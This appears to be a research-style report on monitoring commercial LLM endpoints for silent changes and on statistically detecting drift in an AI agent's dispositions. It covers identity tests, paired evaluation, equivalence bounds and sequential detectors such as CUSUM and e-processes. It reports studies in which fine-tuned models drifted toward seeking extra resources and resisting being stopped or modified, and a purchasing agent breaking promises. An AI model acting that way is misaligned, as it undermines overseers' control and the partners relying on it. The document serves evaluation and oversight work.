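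Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers, sending "x" every hour for more than four months. Each hour, they calculated S for two adjacent windows of 24 answers. Hourly testing with a p-value threshold of 0.05 would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year, so they counted a suspected change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

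The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. Fireworks had nine changes across 14 monitored endpoints, Chutes had 11 across 71, and OpenAI had none across 19. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because the published weights don't change.

No provider confirmed any of these changes. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Without a record of the real changes, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 alarms were false or how many changes the rule missed. At least one alarm was probably trivial. On a Chutes endpoint, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial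 change in how the provider converts tokens to text.

The rule is also better at detecting sudden changes than gradual ones. If a provider moves its traffic to a new model over several weeks, samples from any two adjacent days will be much alike, and S may never reach the threshold. Comparing each new sample with a fixed sample from the date of the original test would avoid this problem.

### Endpoints that return only text

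*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method for endpoints that don't return log probabilities. B3IT relies on the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model picks the most probable token. Most prompts then produce the same first token every time, and a small change in the model usually doesn't alter it.

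For some prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. Tiny fluctuations in the provider's calculations decide between them, so both appear when the user repeats the prompt. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time.

To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one first token. They sample five border inputs 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every later check. They use several inputs because, if two tokens are equally likely, all three samples of one input will give the same token a quarter of the time. This will happen for all five inputs only about once in 1,000 checks.

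On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly monitoring that cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that uses only text, a version of model equality testing, scored 0.61 at a similar cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how thorough the search was. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI had publicly documented one of these changes, in which it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model about twice the size. Customers who used the old name and missed the notice were running a model they had never tested.

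B3IT failed on two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, which includes the first token. A manufacturer whose vendor also hides the reasoning would need a method that compares whole answers.

### What an alarm is worth

An alarm from a monitoring system is evidence that the distribution of answers has changed, but the cause may be unrelated to the agent's dispositions. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares 800 short answers with a baseline every few hours. After it raised an alarm for the provider Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier because a machine had failed. In the researchers' tests, running the same model on different software triggered an alarm at the next check.

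A new inference kernel, the low-level program that does the model's arithmetic, can have the same effect. It may round numbers differently and so shift the probabilities of some tokens, but this gives little reason to expect a purchasing agent to break more promises. Some endpoints also trigger alarms constantly. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues recorded an alarm at nearly every check of a model hosted by DeepInfra, but none for the same model hosted by its developer, Moonshot. A DeepInfra customer could not have repeated a whole test battery after every alarm.

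A hidden system prompt can also trigger an alarm when the model's weights haven't changed. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models with fixed weights, giving each three different system prompts. Model equality testing raised an alarm in 10 of the 15 cases, including three in which the system prompt was a single space. The test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which compares an endpoint with a trusted copy of the model, raised an alarm in eight cases. AgentProv's own test raised an alarm in only one. It is based on which tool a model chooses when several would do the same job, and this choice depends less on the wording of the system prompt.

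Wang and colleagues count all of these as false alarms because the weights had not changed. The manufacturer might disagree, since an instruction its provider secretly added could affect whether the agent keeps its agreements. AgentProv is better for checking which model is running, but it could miss such an instruction because it is insensitive to system prompts.

An alarm also doesn't show whether behavior has become better or worse. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 fictional book reviews with its normal system prompt, 3,000 with an added sentence calling it the saddest model ever, and 3,000 with one calling it the happiest. Both additions also told the model to ignore the sentence. The test detected both changes. Both made the reviews less positive on average, so even someone who knew that the prompt called the model the happiest might have wrongly expected more positive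 reviews.

The size of the statistic is also a poor guide to how much behavior has changed. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming tasks, the maximum mean discrepancy explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. The manufacturer should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to re-measure. To find out whether cooperation has fallen, risen or stayed the same, it has to run the prisoner's dilemma again and separate any difference from noise.

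### What the absence of an alarm is worth

A provider may send only some requests to a different model, to save money or to introduce a new version gradually. This is much harder to detect than a complete replacement. AgentProv raised no alarm when Wang and colleagues sent 60% of requests for GPT-5.4 to the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini.

Honest providers run the same model with different temperatures, default prompts and other settings, so a useful test must not raise an alarm over these differences. In *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, researchers adjusted the thresholds of model equality testing and the rank-based test to allow for such differences. Neither test then ever detected a provider that replaced 10% of 200 answers. The company's own method counts the answers that remain very improbable under the advertised model after adjusting for these settings. It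 detected 10% replacement at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. However, users can't apply it to closed models such as Claude and GPT, because calculating those probabilities requires the model's weights.

Even if the model is unchanged, a growing record of late deliveries or a shortage of parts may change how the agent behaves. Every identity check would still pass, because the checks send the letter "x" in an empty conversation, which contains none of that information. A year without alarms gives the manufacturer some assurance about the vendor's model, but it does not replace revalidation.

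## How is a change in a disposition told apart from noise?

When an alarm or a vendor's announcement leads the manufacturer to rerun the prisoner's dilemma, it has two scores to compare. Suppose its agent cooperated in 70% of rounds in March and 66% in October. The agent may have changed, but even an unchanged agent would score slightly differently the second time. The manufacturer has to know how much an unchanged agent's score usually varies between runs before it can conclude anything from the 4-point drop.

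### The same questions in both waves

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions the testers might have asked. A score can then vary because another sample might have been easier or harder, and because the model might have answered the same questions differently. If a test in October repeats the questions from a test in March, the tester can subtract each question's March score from its October score and average the differences. A question's difficulty affects both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out.

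The variance of the average difference is

Var = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)) / n

where A and B are the scores on each question in the two waves, Cov(A, B) is their covariance, and n is the number of questions. If the two waves have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, which is as good as doubling the number of questions.

Pairing does not remove the randomness in the answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this randomness is usually the larger part in paired comparisons. Averaging several answers per question therefore helps a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by 11 percentage points for a significant result if the tester neither pairs nor averages. Pairing alone reduces this to 8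 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to 2 to 4.

Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove randomness. Doing so changes the behavior under test, and it can turn random variation into differences between questions, which averaging repeated answers cannot remove.

### An instrument for dispositions

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) built a paired test for dispositions, then deliberately changed two models to see what the test could detect. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase.

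The test has three batteries. The self-interest battery tests whether the model turns down options that would give it more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. The oversight battery tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. These two batteries each have 30 questions worded six ways, for 180 prompts per battery. The third battery has 35 clearly harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, each worded one way. A judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, sorted every answer into a few categories, one of which counted as acceptable, or "aligned". Hedged answers counted as not aligned. The score is the aligned rate, which is the share of answers that were aligned. Drift is the difference between two aligned rates, in percentage points.

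Six paraphrases of a question give less information than six separate questions, because a model that objects to being shut down in one wording will probably object in the others. Kaplan therefore resamples whole questions, drawing 30 at random from the 30 with repeats allowed, keeping all the paraphrases of each question together, and recalculating the drift. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% interval. In these data, correlation among paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so treating every answer as independent would have made some intervals far too narrow. Miller found an even larger error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence (nine times the variance).

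### Two samples of an unchanged model

To check that the intervals were the right width, Kaplan ran a null test. Every version of each model answered every prompt twice, and Kaplan compared the two samples as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero even if the judge is biased, because the bias affects both samples equally. Across 40 combinations of model version and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. For oversight, it excluded zero in one case, and for harmful requests, in none.

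A null test can also expose programming errors. Kaplan developed the method for *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), a study of techniques that make models cheaper to run. One of them provably leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, so any measured difference had to come from a mistake. The test revealed two defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

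In the drift study, the models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability in the main self-interest comparisons, and the judge for only 2% to 16%. The rest came from real differences that varied from question to question. A better judge would therefore add little precision, while more questions would add a lot.

Two samples taken on the same day miss some of the variation between a test in March and one in October. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen model on different servers, its scores varied by up to about 3 points. The tester can make a better comparison by running the old and new versions side by side, if the vendor still offers the old one. Otherwise, the tester can estimate the noise by repeating the test after a few weeks with no known changes, though any unannounced change in that period would be mistaken for noise.

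*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides a baseline for noise on a set of moral dilemmas by repeating identical prompts days or weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer to 98.8% of the prompts after two weeks. GPT-5.6 Luna did so for only 85.6% after three to 14 days, but its average position on the dilemmas barely moved, so many individual answers can change without any drift in the disposition.

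### The smallest drift a test can detect

A test's minimum detectable drift is the smallest change it would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. At that probability and a 5% significance level, it equals 2.8 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the measured drift. A result is significant at that level if the measured drift is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured drift would fall below this threshold half the time. The true drift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the measured drift to reach the threshold 80% of the time.

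For Qwen with reasoning on, the minimum detectable drift in self-interest was 3.2 points in the comparison between 0% and 75% harmful training data. It was 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, and 8.3 to 10.8 for Llama. The same 30 questions can detect smaller drifts in Qwen with reasoning on because it gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its score varies little by chance. For the battery of harmful requests, which had 35 questions and no paraphrases, the minimum detectable drift was 11 to 23 points.

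The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the number needed for a finer test is

new number = old number × (old minimum / new minimum)²

If a test with 30 questions can detect a drift of 3.2 points, detecting a drift of 2 points takes 30 × (3.2/2)² ≈ 77 questions, and detecting 1 point takes about 307. Detecting a drift 90% of the time instead of 80% takes about a third more questions.

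Many published comparisons lack this sensitivity. Kaplan calculates that telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, but one well-known test of misalignment has only eight questions. The same problem affects measures other than dispositions. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), comparisons of ways to select video frames used 200 questions and could reliably detect only differences of at least 8 to 10 points, while the gains reported in that field are 1 to 5 points. Testers can catch this problem early by calculating the smallest detectable difference before the experiments, as *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) proposes, though Kaplan did so only afterward.

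### Known doses of harmful training data

To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions with answers. In some versions all the answers were correct, and in others a fixed share, which Kaplan calls the dose, was subtly harmful. Kaplan used LoRA, the light form of fine-tuning that identity checks have trouble detecting.

The main comparisons use the version trained only on correct advice (a dose of 0%) as the baseline, because fine-tuning can change a model even when the data are harmless. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off, relative to the unmodified models. Using the unmodified models as the baseline would have included these drops in the measured effect of the harmful answers.

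The table shows the drift in self-interest. Negative numbers mean fewer aligned answers than at a dose of 0%.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen appears to resist harmful training until harmful data makes up almost all of the training set. When 75% of the data was harmful, its drift was 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +1.4. When Kaplan switched reasoning off and asked the same model the same questions, the drift was 30.4 points. At the same 75% share, Qwen gave harmful advice on medical questions that were not in the training data in 2% of its answers with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

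Kaplan also used a published method to measure how far the models' internal activity had moved in a direction associated with a trait. At a dose of 75%, Qwen's reading for power-seeking had moved 71% as far as at 100%, so the training had clearly changed the model. But such readings are poor evidence of harm by themselves. Training on correct advice had already moved this reading about twice as far as the harmful answers then did, without making the model's behavior more self-interested.

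### What a finding of no drift means

A nonsignificant result can mean that nothing changed, or that the test was too weak to detect the change. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and nearly all of them relied on a merely nonsignificant result.

An equivalence test can support a claim of no meaningful change. The tester chooses a margin, such as 5 points in either direction, and runs two one-sided tests, one against a drop at least that large and one against a rise at least that large. If both tests reject, any drift is probably smaller than the margin. Equivalently, the tester can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies inside the margin. The level is 90% because each one-sided test has a 5% error rate. A drift can be statistically significant and still lie inside the margin, in which case it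 is probably real but too small to matter.

Kaplan reports an equivalence bound for each finding of no drift, which is the smallest margin either side of zero that contains the 90% interval. For Qwen at a dose of 75% with reasoning on, the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. At a dose of 25% with reasoning off, it ran from −9.2 to +0.3, giving a bound of 9.2 points. Neither drift was significant, but the second test can't rule out a drop of 9 points. Even the first bound is somewhat too small, because it leaves out the variation of up to 3 points between servers.

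The tester should fix the margin before seeing the results, because a tester who has seen them can always find one that is just wide enough. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference when planning the experiments but did not formally fix that margin beforehand. A firm should set the margin at the smallest change that would alter a decision.

### Reasoning settings are part of the measure

The bound of 2.9 points holds only for Qwen with reasoning on, so it does not cover a firm that switches reasoning off to save money. Kaplan tested how much reasoning it takes to hide the drift by cutting the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens. At a dose of 75%, the drift was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points after 256 tokens (a few sentences), and longer reasoning made little further difference. At a dose of 100%, the drift was 39.8 points with no reasoning, 20.4 after 256 tokens, and about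 16 with longer budgets.

Kaplan considers three explanations, which may all be partly right. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training override the new tendency. Finally, reasoning raises the aligned rate of every version to near the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences between them, but this effect is too small to account for a gap of 30 points. At a dose of 75%, the model planned to misbehave and then gave an acceptable answer in only 6 of 349 cases.

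How a test handles unfinished answers can also affect whether it detects drift. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded answers that ran out of tokens and asked again. The version trained on correct advice ran out at least once on 30% of the prompts, so the test left out many of the longest deliberations. When Kaplan later cut off long reasoning instead of discarding it, a drift of about 4 points appeared at a dose of 75%, even with 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

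Reasoning can also lower cooperation scores, as it did when Llama-3.3-70B played against copies of itself with a long history. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), the older model GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time in a one-round game about paying into a common pot, but only 33% of the time when the prompt told it to reason in 15 steps. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models contributed less than traditional ones in such games. The manufacturer therefore can't tell in advance whether a test with reasoning on will make its agent look better or worse than it is in use, so it should test with the settings it uses and any others it may switch to.

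The amount a model reasons can change between waves even when the requested setting stays the same. Huang asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a low level of reasoning in June and again in August, under an unchanged model name. The model reasoned in 59% of its runs in June and in none in August. A tester who records only the requested setting would miss this change, which shows up in the number of tokens the model spends on reasoning.

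### One overall score or many separate ones

Before the main study, Kaplan ran a broader battery covering seven dimensions on the unmodified Qwen and its 0% and 100% versions, with reasoning on. At 100%, the overall score changed by −2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4), which is no detectable drift, but self-interest fell by about 18 points. Averaging dilutes such a change. If one of seven equally weighted dimensions falls by 18 points and the others stay the same, the average falls by less than 3.

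Huang found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.6 between June and August. The effect of the order of the printed options on its answers shrank by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091. The effect of whether the question said "approve" or "oppose" was −0.273 both times. The size of the change in the order effect is uncertain because the comparison used only 11 groups of questions, but a tester who had tracked only the wording effect would have concluded that the model was stable.

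Testing each dimension separately avoids this problem but creates more false positives. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. With one test for each of the 28 propensities in the battery by Romero and colleagues, it is 76%. A tester who reports only the most striking of those 28 results will therefore usually report a change even if the agent hasn't changed.

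Holm's method keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With seven tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/7, the next below 0.05/6, and so on, and the tester stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. This lowers sensitivity. At the strictest threshold, the minimum detectable drift is about a quarter larger, and making up for that takes nearly 60% more questions. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) describes limiting this loss by naming one primary comparison in advance and applying Holm's method only to the secondary ones.

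Confirming a surprising result with new questions also helps. Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight for the main study because they had moved most in the preliminary run. Chance had therefore probably exaggerated both changes, so Kaplan wrote new questions for them. Self-interest still dropped at a dose of 100%, but by 12 points instead of 18. The drop in oversight shrank from about 16 points to 3 and was no longer reliable with reasoning on.

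### The purchasing agent's game score

The manufacturer can't apply Kaplan's figures directly to the purchasing agent. They come from two small models, and a researcher induced the drift by fine-tuning, whereas the agent's drift would come from a vendor's update. The figures for most doses come from a single training run. The models answered questions in a chat and played no cooperation games, and saying they would turn down extra resources is different from passing up a gain in a game. The manufacturer can use the same design, but it has to measure the noise in its own test.

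The unit of analysis in the prisoner's dilemma is the game, because the rounds within a game depend on each other. Once both players have defected, they often keep defecting to the end. If the correlation between rounds of the same game is ρ, the variance of an average over ten-round games is 1 + 9ρ times what it would be if the rounds were independent. With a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 rounds in 100 such games carry about as much information as 182 independent rounds.

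In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by resampling whole games. Each model played against itself, so keeping a game together also accounted for the dependence between the two players. The manufacturer can do the same by reducing each game to one number, the share of rounds in which its agent cooperated. It can then pair each March game with an October game that has the same opponent strategy, payoffs and wording. If it plays several games with the same setup, it should resample whole setups, as Kaplan resampled whole questions. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can do paired and clustered comparisons of this kind.

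Small changes to the game can look like drift. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged, and all five of their models changed how often they cooperated. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across ten payoff scales, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37% to 45%. If someone at the manufacturer rewrites the payoffs in cents instead of dollars between the March and October tests, the two scores are no longer comparable.

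Affonso's results give a rough estimate of how many games the comparison needs. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, based on about 70 games, was nearly 8 points wide on each side, which corresponds to a standard error of about 4 points. The difference between two independent waves of that size has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so the minimum detectable drift is about 16 points. Waves of 70 games are therefore enough to detect a large change between versions, such as the 20-point drop in Google's Pro models. Detecting a 10-point change would take about 175 games per wave, and a 5-point change about 700. Pairing should reduce these numbers. The manufacturer can estimate by how much by running the whole test twice in March, which also serves as its null test.

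Suppose it does this, plays 300 paired games in each wave, and gets a standard error of 3 points. The drop from 70% to 66% then has a 95% interval from −9.9 to +1.9, so it isn't significant. The 90% interval runs from −8.9 to +0.9, which gives an equivalence bound of 8.9 points. If the manufacturer had decided in March that only a change of 10 points would affect how it uses the agent, it can treat the disposition as unchanged. If a change of 5 points would matter, the result is inconclusive. The manufacturer would need about 925 games per wave to have an 80% chance of showing that any drift is below 5 points, even if the agent hadn't changed.

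These error rates hold for one planned comparison. If the manufacturer repeats the test every week until it gets a significant result, it will eventually get one even if the agent hasn't changed.

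## How can behavior be monitored continuously without constant false alarms?

The purchasing agent deals with suppliers every day, so the manufacturer could watch its behavior between tests. Suppose a log records whether the agent kept its promise (a cooperation) or broke it (a defection) in each interaction that involves one, and suppose the agent normally defects in 10% of these interactions. The manufacturer needs an alarm rule that stays reliable however often it checks the log.

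### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

If the manufacturer runs a significance test at the 5% level on a fresh batch of interactions every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Testing the whole log each week lowers that chance, because each test shares most of its data with the one before. But with batches of equal size, the chance is still about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 32% after 50, and it keeps rising toward 100% with more tests.

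Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed that repeated checking makes errors more likely, using simulated data whose true average never changed. They calculated an ordinary lower limit for the average, which should be wrong at most 10% of the time, and it met that standard at any single sample size. But when they updated the limit as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%. The problem also occurs with real data. In *Who Drifted* (2026), an ordinary test repeated after every observation raised false alarms on 75% of the drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

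The manufacturer could divide the 5% among the tests. If each test's share shrinks with the square of its number, the shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. But the 50th test then needs a p-value below about 0.00001 to raise an alarm. This correction is less sensitive than it could be because it doesn't account for the overlap between the tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas got tighter limits with methods built for continuous monitoring.

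### Average run length and detection delay

Two measures describe the performance of a monitor that runs indefinitely. Its average run length is the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes. Its detection delay is the average number of observations between a change and the alarm. The delay can depend on when the change happens and on the observations before it, so researchers often report the worst case. Raising the alarm threshold increases both measures, which makes false alarms less frequent but detection slower.

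### CUSUM

CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. It needs the old rate of defection and the new rate that the user wants to detect:

1. Start the total at zero.
2. After each interaction, add the logarithm of the outcome's probability at the new rate divided by its probability at the old rate.
3. If the total is below zero, set it back to zero.
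4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose the manufacturer wants to detect a rise in the defection rate from 10% to 20%. Each defection adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693 to the total, because defection is twice as likely at the new rate. Cooperation is slightly less likely, so each instance adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118, which lowers the total. At a 10% defection rate, the total falls by an average of 0.037 per interaction, so it stays close to the floor. At 20%, it rises by an average of 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118, or about 0.044.

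With the threshold at ln 1000 = 6.91, the total takes roughly 6.91/0.0444 = 156 interactions to get from zero to an alarm. This threshold guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 interactions before a false alarm. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves this guarantee for a much wider class of monitors.

The guarantee is conservative, because if interactions are independent and the old rate is exactly 10%, a standard approximation gives a true average run length of about 27,000. Under those conditions, a threshold of about 3.7 would be enough for an average run length of 1,000 and would cut the delay to roughly 85 interactions. When both the old and new rates are known, no other method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM.

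### Page-Hinkley, DDM and ADWIN

The manufacturer may not know the old or new rate exactly. Other classical detectors estimate the old rate from the stream and don't require a new rate.

The Page-Hinkley test counts each defection as 1 and each cooperation as 0, and it estimates the old rate as the average of all observations so far. It subtracts this average and a small allowance from each observation, then adds the result to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total has climbed more than a set distance above its lowest past value. The allowance stops very small increases in the rate from building up into an alarm.

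The drift detection method (DDM) was designed to track the error rate of a predictive model. To use it here, the manufacturer would count each defection as an error. After i interactions with an error rate p, DDM calculates the standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3 × s_min. The user then restarts DDM with the data collected since the warning.

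If the agent defects in exactly 10% of its first 200 interactions and 20% of later ones, DDM gives a warning after about 57 more interactions and declares drift after about 165. If the change comes after 2,000 interactions instead of 200, DDM takes about 315 to declare drift, because the defection rate it tracks is an average over the whole log and the earlier interactions dilute the change.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) avoids this dilution by discarding old data. It keeps a window of recent observations and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it drops the oldest data and repeats the check. The limit is

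ε = √((2/m) × σ² × ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) × ln(2/δ′)

where σ² is the variance in the window and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ for parts of n₀ and n₁ observations. δ′ is the error rate the user will accept, divided by the length of the window. At an error rate of 5%, ADWIN would need more than 800 interactions on each side of the change to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. CUSUM needs far fewer in this example partly because the manufacturer has told it both rates, and the detectors also have different false-alarm rates.

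Mistakes in such formulas can go unnoticed, because a detector that raises no alarms may be broken or may simply have had no change to detect. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) first used a version of ADWIN that left out the variance term and never raised an alarm. A simple way to check that a detector works is to run it on a stream with an artificial change.

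### Betting against the old rate

A manufacturer that wants no false alarms, or almost none, needs a stronger guarantee than an average run length. An e-process provides one. It is a running measure of evidence that can be checked at any time without raising the overall probability of a false alarm, and it is easiest to understand as a bet against the hypothesis that behavior has not changed.

The manufacturer starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each defection multiplies the stake by 2, and each cooperation multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889. These are the likelihood ratios whose logarithms CUSUM adds up. If the agent still defects 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) = 1, so the expected stake stays at 1. A large stake is therefore evidence that the rate has changed.

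In general, an e-process is a sequence of nonnegative numbers E₁, E₂, … whose expected value is at most 1 under the old behavior, whatever rule the user follows to decide when to stop. Ville's inequality then limits how often it can become large:

P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

With α = 0.05, the manufacturer raises an alarm if the stake ever reaches 20. Without a change, the chance of this is at most 5%. If it were higher, someone who planned to stop at 20 would expect to end up with more than the original stake of 1, which is impossible in a fair game.

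If the agent defects 20% of the time from the start, the stake takes about ln 20/0.0444 = 67 interactions to reach 20. If the change comes only after 200 interactions, the logarithm of the stake has by then fallen by about 200 × 0.037 = 7.3, which leaves a stake of less than 0.001. The stake has to recover from these losses before it can reach 20, so the alarm comes about 233 interactions after the change. After 2,000 interactions without a change, the delay would be about 1,720. The delay grows because the e-process accumulates evidence against a change and gives old evidence as much weight as recent evidence.

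### Restarting at every step

Shin and colleagues solve this problem with e-detectors, which start a new bet at every interaction, so one bet starts just before the change and has no old losses to win back. The CUSUM version uses the largest current stake. This is the same as the CUSUM above, where resetting a negative total to zero amounts to dropping a losing bet and starting a new one.

The Shiryaev-Roberts version adds up all the stakes. The user only has to store the sum. After each interaction, they add 1 to it for the new bet and multiply the result by the latest likelihood ratio. The sum reaches any given threshold at least as early as the maximum does, so Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the user can't calculate a more exact threshold for CUSUM.

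Each observation adds one bet with an expected value of at most 1 to an e-detector, so at any stopping time the e-detector's expected value is at most the expected number of observations so far. If the alarm threshold is 1,000, its value at the alarm is at least 1,000, so the average number of observations before a false alarm is also at least 1,000.

A guarantee on average run length is weaker than the one Ville's inequality provides. A monitor with an average run length of 1,000 interactions could raise about 100 false alarms in 100,000 interactions if the manufacturer resets it after each one, and the first could come well before the thousandth interaction. An e-process with its threshold at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

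Shin and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the starting stakes of all the bets total at most 1. For example, the j-th bet could start with 1/(j(j + 1)), so the stakes would be 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The table shows roughly how many interactions each rule needs to detect a rise from 10% to 20%.

| Rule | False alarms if nothing changes | Change at the start | Change after 200 interactions | Change after 2,000 |
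|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, alarm at ln 1000 | At least 1,000 interactions apart on average | 156 | 156 | 156 |
| One e-process, alarm at 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | 67 | 233 | 1,720 |
| Restarts with shrinking stakes, alarm at 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | 83 | 248 | 410 |

A single e-process works well if the manufacturer knows when a change may have happened. When the vendor announces a new version, the manufacturer can start a new e-process that day and expect an alarm after about 67 interactions if defections have doubled. An e-detector works better for unannounced changes.

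The size of the change is usually unknown too. A CUSUM tuned to a rate of 20% tends to fall whenever the true rate is below about 14.5%, so it could take a very long time to detect a lasting rise to 13%. The average of several e-detectors is still an e-detector, so the manufacturer can average ones tuned to 13%, 20% and 40% without losing the guarantee. The 2022 review *Sequential change-point detection* describes the same approach.

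### When the old rate is an estimate

The figures so far assume that the manufacturer knows the old rate is 10%. If it was 12% all along, the average multiplier is about 1.02 instead of 1. The bet is then slightly favorable even if nothing changes, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. A cautious manufacturer can use the upper end of its estimate as the old rate, though detecting a change will then take longer.

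Monitoring can also use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each moment, that all contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. For an ordinary 95% interval, that probability holds only at one moment chosen in advance. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives a formula for data with a standard deviation of 1. After 1,000 observations, the formula gives an interval of ±0.130, about twice as wide as the ordinary ±0.062, because it allows the data to be checked at any time.

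Shekhar and Ramdas calculate one confidence sequence forward from the first observation and another backward from the latest, and raise an alarm when the two no longer overlap. If the rate has changed, the first settles near the old rate and the second near the new one. If the rate hasn't changed and each sequence has an error probability of α, the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least 1/(2α). The method doesn't require knowing either rate in advance, but it does need enough data from before the change to estimate the old rate. If an agent changed after its first few interactions, its log would look almost the same as that of an agent that had always behaved in the new way.

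### Alarms for harmful changes only

A change in behavior may be harmless or welcome. If the agent starts keeping more of its promises, the manufacturer doesn't need an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore monitor the risk, which is the average loss, and raise an alarm only if it has risen by more than a tolerance. In this example the risk is the rate of defection.

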